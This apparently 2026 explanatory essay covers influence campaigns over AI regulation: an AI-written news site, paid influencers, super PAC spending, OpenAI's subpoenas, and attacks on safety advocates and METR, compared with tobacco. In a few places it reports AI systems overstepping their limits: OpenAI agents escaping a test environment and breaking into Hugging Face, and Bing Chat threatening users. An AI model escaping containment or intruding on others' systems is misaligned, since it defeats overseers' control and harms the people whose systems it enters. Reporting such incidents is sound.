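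Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, found no public trace of a Michael Chen at the site. The site had no named editors or bylines and had published 94 articles since launching on 29 December 2025. A commercial detector classed 69 per cent of them as entirely machine-written and another 28 per cent as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's code also suggested that AI was writing the articles, as it contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. An automated reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, and the operators had published them anyway. The operators typically took 44 seconds to deal with all the problems raised in an article.

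Only about 15 per cent of the articles were about AI. Many of the others favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency firms or Republican Senate candidates, so the site looks more like a service for a public relations firm's clients than a project of the AI industry. The AI articles criticised Anthropic and states that regulate AI, and blamed campaigners' rhetoric for violence against OpenAI.

One article attacked John Sherman, a broadcaster and AI safety advocate, for saying on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks. A journalist could fairly have reported the remark, but the site also named the clients of Sherman's unrelated consulting business and said it had asked them whether they would keep working with him. Philip Morris had similarly proposed writing to scientists' deans.

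Johnston inferred that Leading the Future was paying for the site. The inference went through several intermediaries, and the evidence was much stronger for some steps than for others.

| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The site to Patrick Hynes, president of the firm Novus Public Affairs | Hynes wrote or retweeted two of the only four posts on X that linked to the site. One article quoted him, and others suited his firm's clients | Suggestive, but Johnston found no record of ownership or payment |
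| Novus to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm | Novus named Targeted Victory as a client on its own website | Strong evidence of a business relationship, but not that it involved the site |
| Targeted Victory to Leading the Future | Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the super PAC | Strong and public |
| Leading the Future to the articles | The articles made the same arguments as the super PAC and its allies | Weak, since many people hold those views |
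| Leading the Future to OpenAI | Brockman's donation and Lehane's early advice | Strong evidence of personal ties, but OpenAI denies funding or directing the group |

A series of inferences like this is less certain than any single step in it. For example, a reader might think it 70 per cent likely that Hynes's firm ran the site and, if it did, 70 per cent likely that it published the AI articles on behalf of Leading the Future. The chance that both were true would then be 49 per cent.

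Leading the Future's reply made the connection much more likely. The group said it did not use the site and had not known of it before the article appeared. But its statement, reprinted in the newsletter Obsolete, added, "It appears that a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge". Johnston had been unable to document that a contractor of the super PAC had used the site. The group said it had stopped working with the vendor, but did not name the vendor or explain what the vendor had used the site for.

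The claim of ignorance could be true, because political consultants often pass work to other firms, but it is hard to check. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge reported that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. Paying through such companies can keep the final recipient out of public filings, and a watchdog group alleges that the payments broke disclosure rules. Nobody has produced internal papers about Acutus like those that exposed the tobacco industry's front groups.

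Outside reporters confirmed less than readers might assume from the number of headlines. The Tom's Hardware article *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* repeated the findings and credited them to Johnston. In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore called the links to OpenAI circumstantial and "not a smoking gun". Landymore got no answer from the company before publication.

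People the site had contacted provided some confirmation. The campaign group PauseAI said in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that Michael Chen had written to it in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, had already posted on LinkedIn that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with the site, which he believed was the work of independent journalists.

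Hardly anyone read the articles. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) called the site a dismal failure and reported in August that it had published nothing new since the exposure. The site's operators may have intended the articles for AI systems, since they gave AI companies' web crawlers liberal permission to collect them and added files meant for chatbots. People could have encountered the site's claims in a chatbot's answer without visiting the site, though nobody has shown that this happened.

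### Influencers and anonymous accounts

The second case is better documented because the campaign approached Taylor Lorenz, a reporter who covers paid influencers. SM4, a marketing agency working for Build American AI, invited Lorenz to take part in the spring of 2026. Lorenz's WIRED article *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* (2026) described the campaign after several other creators had confirmed receiving similar offers.

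Agencies were offering creators deals such as $5,000 for a single TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a danger to Americans. The sample lines included a parent's worry that China might get "personal data from me and my kids". Earlier posts were gentler. In one, Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, said that AI let her focus on what mattered most and that the country should invest in American AI. Strahle and two other creators labelled their posts as advertisements but did not say who had paid for them. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from a group hostile to the network, reproduces a passage about the briefing document, in which Build American AI said it wanted to reach beyond left-leaning lifestyle and family accounts to political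 commentators and business figures.

Viewers could see from the label that somebody had paid for the message, but not who. The acknowledgment in Peter Lee's paper on Japanese smokers likewise left out the fact most useful for judging the paper. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, responded to WIRED by complaining about "dark money doomer groups" on the other side. Such groups exist, but their conduct doesn't justify leaving a sponsor unnamed.

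The influencer campaign was covert persuasion, but it did not manufacture doubt as the tobacco industry did. The messages WIRED quoted did not dispute any research finding or mention any researcher. A person can sincerely think that the United States should stay ahead of China and also accept every warning about AI.

Lorenz and Johnston linked Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides of the debate. "Doomers are dumb" took its name from a mocking term for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. "John Doomer" posed as one of those people. Two weeks before an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, it posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". People associated with the super PAC later blamed that sort of language for the attack.

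According to Transformer, Build American AI admitted in June that an outside vendor was behind anonymous accounts that the two had exposed. A fake extremist can make a whole group look dangerous without anyone having to answer the group's arguments. It isn't known whether the vendor intended this or meant the account as a joke, or whether anyone at Build American AI had approved it. Days earlier, OpenAI had published a statement that groups campaigning on AI should not use such tactics.

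### Alex Bores and the November elections

The networks spent far more on candidates than anyone is known to have spent on Acutus or the influencers. Spending against a politician differs from an effort to discredit researchers because voters expect attacks in a campaign, the payments appear in public filings, and a legislator who writes a law has to defend it.

The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

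Calvin told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), that the backlash against Leading the Future had lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Piper also argues that the attacks backfired. They may have, but Public First's $15 million could also explain much of his rise, and there is no way to know how the primary would have gone without either network's money. By mid-June, Leading the Future had endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions to defeat Bores, one of its authors.

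After the primaries the networks became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, WIRED found. These are the results in some of the closer races where either network had spent money, from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*:

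| Race | AI money | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that promotes data centres | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary | Buckhout lost |
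| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

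White puts the South Carolina figure lower, at nearly $4.1 million. Every Republican in the table except Ricketts lost, whichever network was involved in the race. Democrats had a very good year, also winning Senate seats in Texas and Kansas, so party probably mattered much more than the AI money. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), but two of its own candidates in the table also lost.

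A super PAC's high win rate does not show that its money worked. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) examines Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied. Fairshake boasted of backing winners in 92 per cent of its races, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that such groups get their influence mainly from politicians' fear of them, and that a few expensive defeats can weaken that fear.

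The industry's money may even have become a handicap. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same night. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than three quarters of people had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. Much of this hostility concerned electricity, jobs and local building, which people can judge without trusting any AI safety researcher. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

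## Pressure on named AI safety researchers and organisations

Public First outspent Leading the Future in defence of Alex Bores. Researchers and small nonprofits seldom have a defender with that much money. In 2025 and 2026, some people who warn about AI faced legal demands or a burst of hostile publicity. The companies and officials responsible usually gave reasons for their actions.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

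In early August 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, and on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to Krietzberg (2025) in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*. By mid-October OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News reported in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). All the subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal battle with its co-founder Elon Musk, and OpenAI suggested that the nonprofits had some connection to him.

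OpenAI wanted to know who funded Encode and whether the group had been in touch with Musk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. By Calvin's account, the company also demanded his communications with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a state law on AI transparency that Encode had helped to draft. Tyler Johnston's watchdog group, The Midas Project, got a nearly identical subpoena covering all its communications with journalists, legislators, former OpenAI employees and other campaigners.

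Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was intimidating anyone. He said Encode had sided with Musk early on and so become part of the case, and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. A sheriff had delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home, which Kwon called standard procedure. Kwon also said OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to make it consistent with other standards, but Calvin says the company tried to gut the law.

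Kwon's explanation accounts for some of the recipients and some of the questions. Encode had taken a side in the lawsuit, but few of the others had any part in it. The San Francisco Foundation told NBC News that it had criticised OpenAI because it works in philanthropy and OpenAI is in effect one of the largest nonprofits in history. OpenAI could have found out whether Musk was paying these groups by asking about their funding. Calvin says that Musk has never funded Encode, and Johnston wrote that he would have been happy to answer a question about funding. A group's letters to legislators about a transparency law would matter to the case only if Musk was behind the lobbying.

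American lawyers routinely ask for more documents than they need, so broad demands don't prove that OpenAI wanted to frighten anyone, but the recipients had to deal with them whatever the motive. Johnston pointed out that the demands arrived while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve OpenAI's new for-profit structure, which The Midas Project had questioned in an open letter. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but warned against tactics that would make the company "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

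### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In October 2025 Kwon and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, separately alleged that some safety advocates were acting in their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that safety groups called the allegations another attempt to intimidate critics.

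Sacks went further in November, writing on X that Americans' distrust of AI was the work of a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the charge to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt argued that much of their money came from a few donors linked to effective altruism. The donors included Dustin Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was later convicted of fraud.

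Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, was by far the largest donor on Weiss-Blatt's list. It replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed some unprecedented risks, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them.

The money is real and substantial, but the $1 billion covers efforts to study the risk as well as efforts to publicise it, so the amount spent on publicity is smaller. Many of the groups on the map use similar language without necessarily working together. As evidence that the money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides Open Philanthropy's spending, so the poll does not show that the spending caused the gap.

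### Washington from April to July 2026

In April 2026 the US government removed Collin Burns, an AI safety researcher, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small division of the Commerce Department that assesses new AI models. His removal counts as pressure only if the reason was his views or whom he had worked with, and the removal alone does not establish that.

The centre has been unstable in other ways. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job, without giving a reason, as Collins (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*. By November, "Super Intelligence" had replaced "AI" in the centre's name. It still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Whatever the reason, the centre can't contradict the president about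 AI risk if it publishes nothing. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

On 21 July six Republican members of the House asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on American AI policy. Their letter was about opposition to data centres and other AI infrastructure, and it named no AI safety researchers. The members cited Chinese and Russian state media, and nonprofits linked to Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China. Two days later one of the six, Nathaniel Moran, joined the Democrat Ted Lieu in introducing a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, so he at least was not trying to silence warnings about AI.

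Lieu's bill was a response to an incident in which experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two companies disclosed the incident on 21 July. A week later, about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the government to slow the automation of AI development.

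### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic making models more capable through his work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

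Anthropic's leaders largely agreed with Coxon, though they had an obvious reason to discredit him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Amodei then proposed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, citing as an example METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models.

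Coxon told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he had spent four months at Anthropic and left two months before any of his shares vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from a rise in the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. Coxon was reporting what people inside the companies believe and his own prediction of where competition would lead. He had not uncovered a particular act of wrongdoing, and people could reasonably have challenged him on that.

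### Attacks on Coxon and on effective altruism

Many of Coxon's critics wrote about his past instead. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards human-level AI, argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon was not an ordinary programmer frightened by his own work. In 2021, before he worked on large language models, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics through technology. The college had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. Goertzel also wrote that Coxon had received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. He admitted that the exact figure was "online gossip at this point", because the records no longer seemed to be public.

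If the history is right, the popular story that Coxon became alarmed by what he saw at work is wrong. Someone who already feared AI may interpret ambiguous events in a laboratory more darkly than colleagues do. But Goertzel also inferred that Coxon had timed his resignation for maximum effect as part of an organised media strategy. His evidence was Coxon's background and the advice of a careers charity, 80,000 Hours, that people should join AI companies and change them from within. That advice is public, and many people follow it without anyone directing them. Goertzel did not dispute Coxon's technical ability, and said he would probably hire him if he weren't a "doomer".

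Within a week government officials were attacking the whole movement. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) describes a Defense Department post on X with the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks, who had left office but still advised the president, repeated his phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that he also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China.

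The following week a memo about effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained the memo and report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. The adviser claimed that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animals. The adviser also called the family and professional links between Amodei, his sister Daniela and the movement "The Anthropic knot". Both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists. The adviser listed abortion and veganism among the movement's faults without tying either to Amodei.

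The administration explains its hostility by saying that the movement's view of AI would make the United States fall behind China, which is an ordinary political argument. Some of the hostility also came from a bad falling-out between Anthropic and the administration earlier in the year. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Not all the criticism came from the right. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's claims about AI safety were "bullshit". Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published by the left-wing news site The Intercept, that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away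 from data centres and military AI.

The attacks did not visibly calm the public. In a Politico poll that week, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Hashim and colleagues report that in another poll, 60 per cent of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. Neither poll can show how opinion would have moved without the attacks.

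### Can METR be independent?

METR drew more criticism than any other organisation because Amodei had just proposed it as a watchdog. The *New York Post* article *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 15 September 2026) called its staff "woke elitists" and "globalists who believe in open borders". Neither description is evidence about whether METR tests models competently.

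Other critics raised a conflict of interest that anyone choosing an evaluator should consider. Bass (2026) wrote on X that Good Ventures held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and that the foundation was the main funder of the network around METR. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". METR has said that it takes no money from the leading AI companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). If so, the payroll claim is false, but people who profit from Anthropic's success could still be helping to pay for its evaluator.

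The personal ties are better documented. METR itself disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined only after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at the companies are well placed to judge their models.

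Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, holds METR to the standard for accountants, under which an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. This criticism is nearly the opposite of the *Post*'s. Gyges fears that METR will be too weak to restrain Anthropic, as might someone very worried about AI.

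METR kept its public role. On 30 September its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026) to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would publish its results. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. That standard does not clearly cover an evaluator whose donors hold equity in the company.

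METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI's contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic removed commercially sensitive details from the report before publication. On 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give a British parliamentary committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The critics were right on this point, which does not depend on METR's politics.

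### Ten thousand posts

Johnston suspected that the backlash had help from the AI industry, and spent more than two weeks collecting posts on X. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published in the newsletter Model Republic, he describes using keyword searches and AI tools to gather more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts spreading the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated for a long time, and each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

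Many of the most active accounts had ties to the industry or the government. Johnston names Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He also names the White House, the *All-In* podcast, which has links to the White House and Innovation Council Action, and Alliance for the Future, a group that opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors. A handful of commentators had uncertain links. Other heavy posters, including Brian Roemmele and the health blogger Mike Adams, had no known ties to the industry. A few were on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismisses safety fears as industry hype.

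This is good evidence that people with a financial or political stake joined in and amplified the attacks, but much weaker evidence that they planned them together. Coxon's posts had 173 million views, and Amodei had just named METR in a prominent essay, so anyone who disliked AI regulation had a reason to post about both that week. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that the accounts were coordinating or reacting separately. If coordination would produce such a spike 95 per cent of the time and separate reactions 90 per cent of the time, seeing the spike should raise the observer's estimate of coordination from 50 per cent to only about 51. Shared drafts, instructions or payments would be much stronger evidence, as were the offers and briefing document that Taylor Lorenz had seen in the influencer campaign.

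Johnston looked for accounts that were pushing the attacks, so his sample doesn't show what share of all critics have industry ties, or whether people with such ties post about AI just as heavily in an ordinary week. He also has a stake, since OpenAI had subpoenaed his group. He concedes that safety organisations are well funded, are running a determined publicity effort of their own, and deserve scepticism too.

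### What the critics can document

Two long reports made the case against the safety groups. The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) on 21 September. The report argued that AI companies, evaluators, philanthropists and the journalists they subsidise were reinforcing one another, much as the earlier field of "counter-disinformation" had done. In October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), a *Stanford Review* investigation, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown.

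Both reports mix claims that a reader can check with remarks about people's opinions.

| Claim | Type | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the US government (Foundation for Freedom Online) | Funding, checkable | Little, since the same government was resisting AI regulation |
| Investors in AI companies also support the organisations that assess them (Foundation for Freedom Online) | Funding, checkable | A real conflict of interest that evaluators should disclose |
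| METR's chief executive has argued for open borders (Foundation for Freedom Online) | Opinion | Nothing about METR's tests |
| Page Hedley, a leader of a group that supported *Pacing the Frontier*, was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund (Wang) | Funding and career, checkable | Little, since FTX collapsed in 2022 and Hedley joined in 2024 |
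| Anthropic is a leading source of campaign donations to Lieu and to Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced another AI bill (Wang) | Funding, checkable | A fair reason to examine both bills closely |
| Hedley has had an account on an effective altruism forum since 2015 (Wang) | Association | That he has been interested in the movement for a long time |

Wang shows that many of the people behind the letter knew one another and shared funders. The two nonprofits that helped to organise it, Encode and Hedley's Guidelight AI Standards, were openly named as supporters. But this evidence is not enough to justify the word "premeditated". The sequence began when OpenAI's own agents broke into another company, which no campaigner could have scheduled. Campaigners who have prepared arguments and contacts in advance will respond quickly to any such event. The accounts in Johnston's analysis also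 fit this description, and Wang's evidence of coordination has much the same weakness as Johnston's.

The Foundation for Freedom Online's main example is Aviv Ovadya, who advised an OpenAI programme on public participation in AI rules. In 2021 he had suggested alternatives to restoring or banning Trump's Facebook account, such as delaying posts by seven days. People who care about free speech may reasonably want to know this about an adviser on AI rules, but it has no bearing on whether a model can escape from a test environment.

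### Who did what

Among these events, only OpenAI's subpoenas are a documented action by an AI company against particular critics. OpenAI acknowledges serving them but denies intending to intimidate anyone. It demanded information well beyond the subpoenas' stated purpose and subpoenaed groups that had no part in the lawsuit. This is a fair reason to suspect pressure, but it does not prove it.

The attacks by Sacks, Trump and the Defense Department were political action, as was the memo that circulated in the White House. All but the memo were public from the start. Burns's removal was also a government decision, though it shouldn't count as retaliation without evidence of the reason for it. The July 2026 letter was political too, but it targeted opponents of AI infrastructure.

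Goertzel, Bass, Gyges, the Foundation for Freedom Online and the *Stanford Review* wrote commentary with no known sponsor. Johnston thought some of the tabloid articles looked planted, but that suspicion is no better than Goertzel's about Coxon. The posts by Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz fall between company action and independent comment. Both have an obvious stake in the outcome, but they posted under their own names, so readers could take it into account.

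## How far the AI dispute resembles the earlier ones

Researchers were comparing AI companies with cigarette companies years before OpenAI sent its subpoenas. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), the risk researcher Seth Baum warned that companies might promote doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to avoid regulation. He thought such a campaign would probably succeed because the subject was uncertain and companies could already quote plenty of sceptics. But he judged that most of the scepticism he saw then was honest. He based his prediction on the history of tobacco, climate change and industrial chemicals, and had no internal documents from an AI company.

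### Academic comparisons with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) identifies four things that tobacco companies gained by funding academics: a responsible image, influence over universities' decisions, influence over what scientists studied, and contact with academics who might be useful to them. It then looks for the same four gains among 14 technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI.

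Leaked documents show Google's public relations staff telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. In 2016, Google, Facebook and other companies founded the Partnership on AI to study how AI affects society. Some of its nonprofit members concluded that they had no power in it and were there to make it look legitimate, and the human rights group Access Now left.

Other similarities to the earlier disputes are weaker. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had an organiser with current or recent ties to a big technology company. But these companies employ so many AI researchers that chance could explain much of this. If 30 per cent of researchers had such ties and each workshop had six organisers picked at random, about 88 per cent of workshops would have at least one organiser with ties.

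Abdalla and Abdalla call the analogy with tobacco imperfect and admit they use it partly because tobacco money in universities disgusts people. They do not accuse technology companies of distorting research on purpose, since it took lawsuits to reveal what the tobacco companies had intended. They argue that industry money distorts research whatever the intention, which fits Holman and Bruner's simulations of drug research. Abdalla and Abdalla's examples mostly concern the ethics and fairness of AI products, so they have little bearing on the dispute over catastrophic risk.

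*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) applied the comparison to AI regulation in general. It describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change. Companies promoted biased science and said there was too little evidence to act. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell worry that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy could also delay regulation. In 2024, for example, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill, partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

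Casper and colleagues illustrate the likeness by printing three quotations and inviting readers to guess who said each one. One is from Lofgren's letter, one from a cancer doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, and one from Fred Singer, who argued against climate action in 1990. The quotations sound alike, but this isn't evidence of a campaign, and Casper and colleagues warn against jumping to conclusions from quotations.

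They have better evidence about a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which called for a high standard of proof for any "highly committal" policy. Five of its seventeen authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research and a co-founder of the software company Databricks, had company positions that the article did not list. The authors later added a note saying that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies. Readers could have looked up these prominent jobs, unlike the tobacco industry's role in Peter Lee's paper on Japanese smokers. The authors should still have disclosed them in an article meant to influence regulation.

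The two groups agree on more than the word "playbook" suggests. The 2024 article also called for testing models and reporting incidents, and Casper and colleagues mainly want rules that would help people find and study the risks. Their most persuasive point is that companies hold much of the evidence. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Governments may therefore wait a long time for evidence if they don't first require companies to disclose it.

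### Companies that warn about their own products

Cigarette companies spent decades denying that their product was dangerous, whereas the leaders of the main AI companies say that theirs might be catastrophic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. In November he added principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But he still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

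In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better.

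Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Their call for limits resembles DuPont's 1974 pledge on CFCs, which cost the company nothing at the time. But OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and that this hurt its competitive position. Anthropic has already let in outside evaluators.

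A person can also warn about a hazard and still fight particular rules about it. Brockman, for example, is a main donor to Leading the Future, which spent millions against Alex Bores. He may sincerely prefer one national standard to many state laws. Even so, he has both paid for a campaign against strict regulation and signed a call for limits, which has no close parallel in the tobacco dispute.

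### What AI researchers expect

Specialists disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks deserved higher priority.

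On one version of the question, the median answer was 5 per cent and the average was 16.2 per cent. A very worried minority can pull the average that far above the median. For example, if 80 out of 100 people said 5 per cent and the other 20 said 61 per cent, the median and average would be the same as these.

The difference could decide whether an official acts. In Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon's model, the official compares the square of the expected severity with the fixed cost of a rule. Suppose the severity of a catastrophe is 100 and the fixed cost is 50. At a probability of 5 per cent, the expected severity is 5, whose square is 25, and the official does nothing. At 16.2 per cent, the square is about 262, and the official acts. Someone who wanted to prevent a rule would therefore only need to persuade the official that the typical researcher's estimate was a better guide than the average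 estimate, without claiming that the danger was imaginary.

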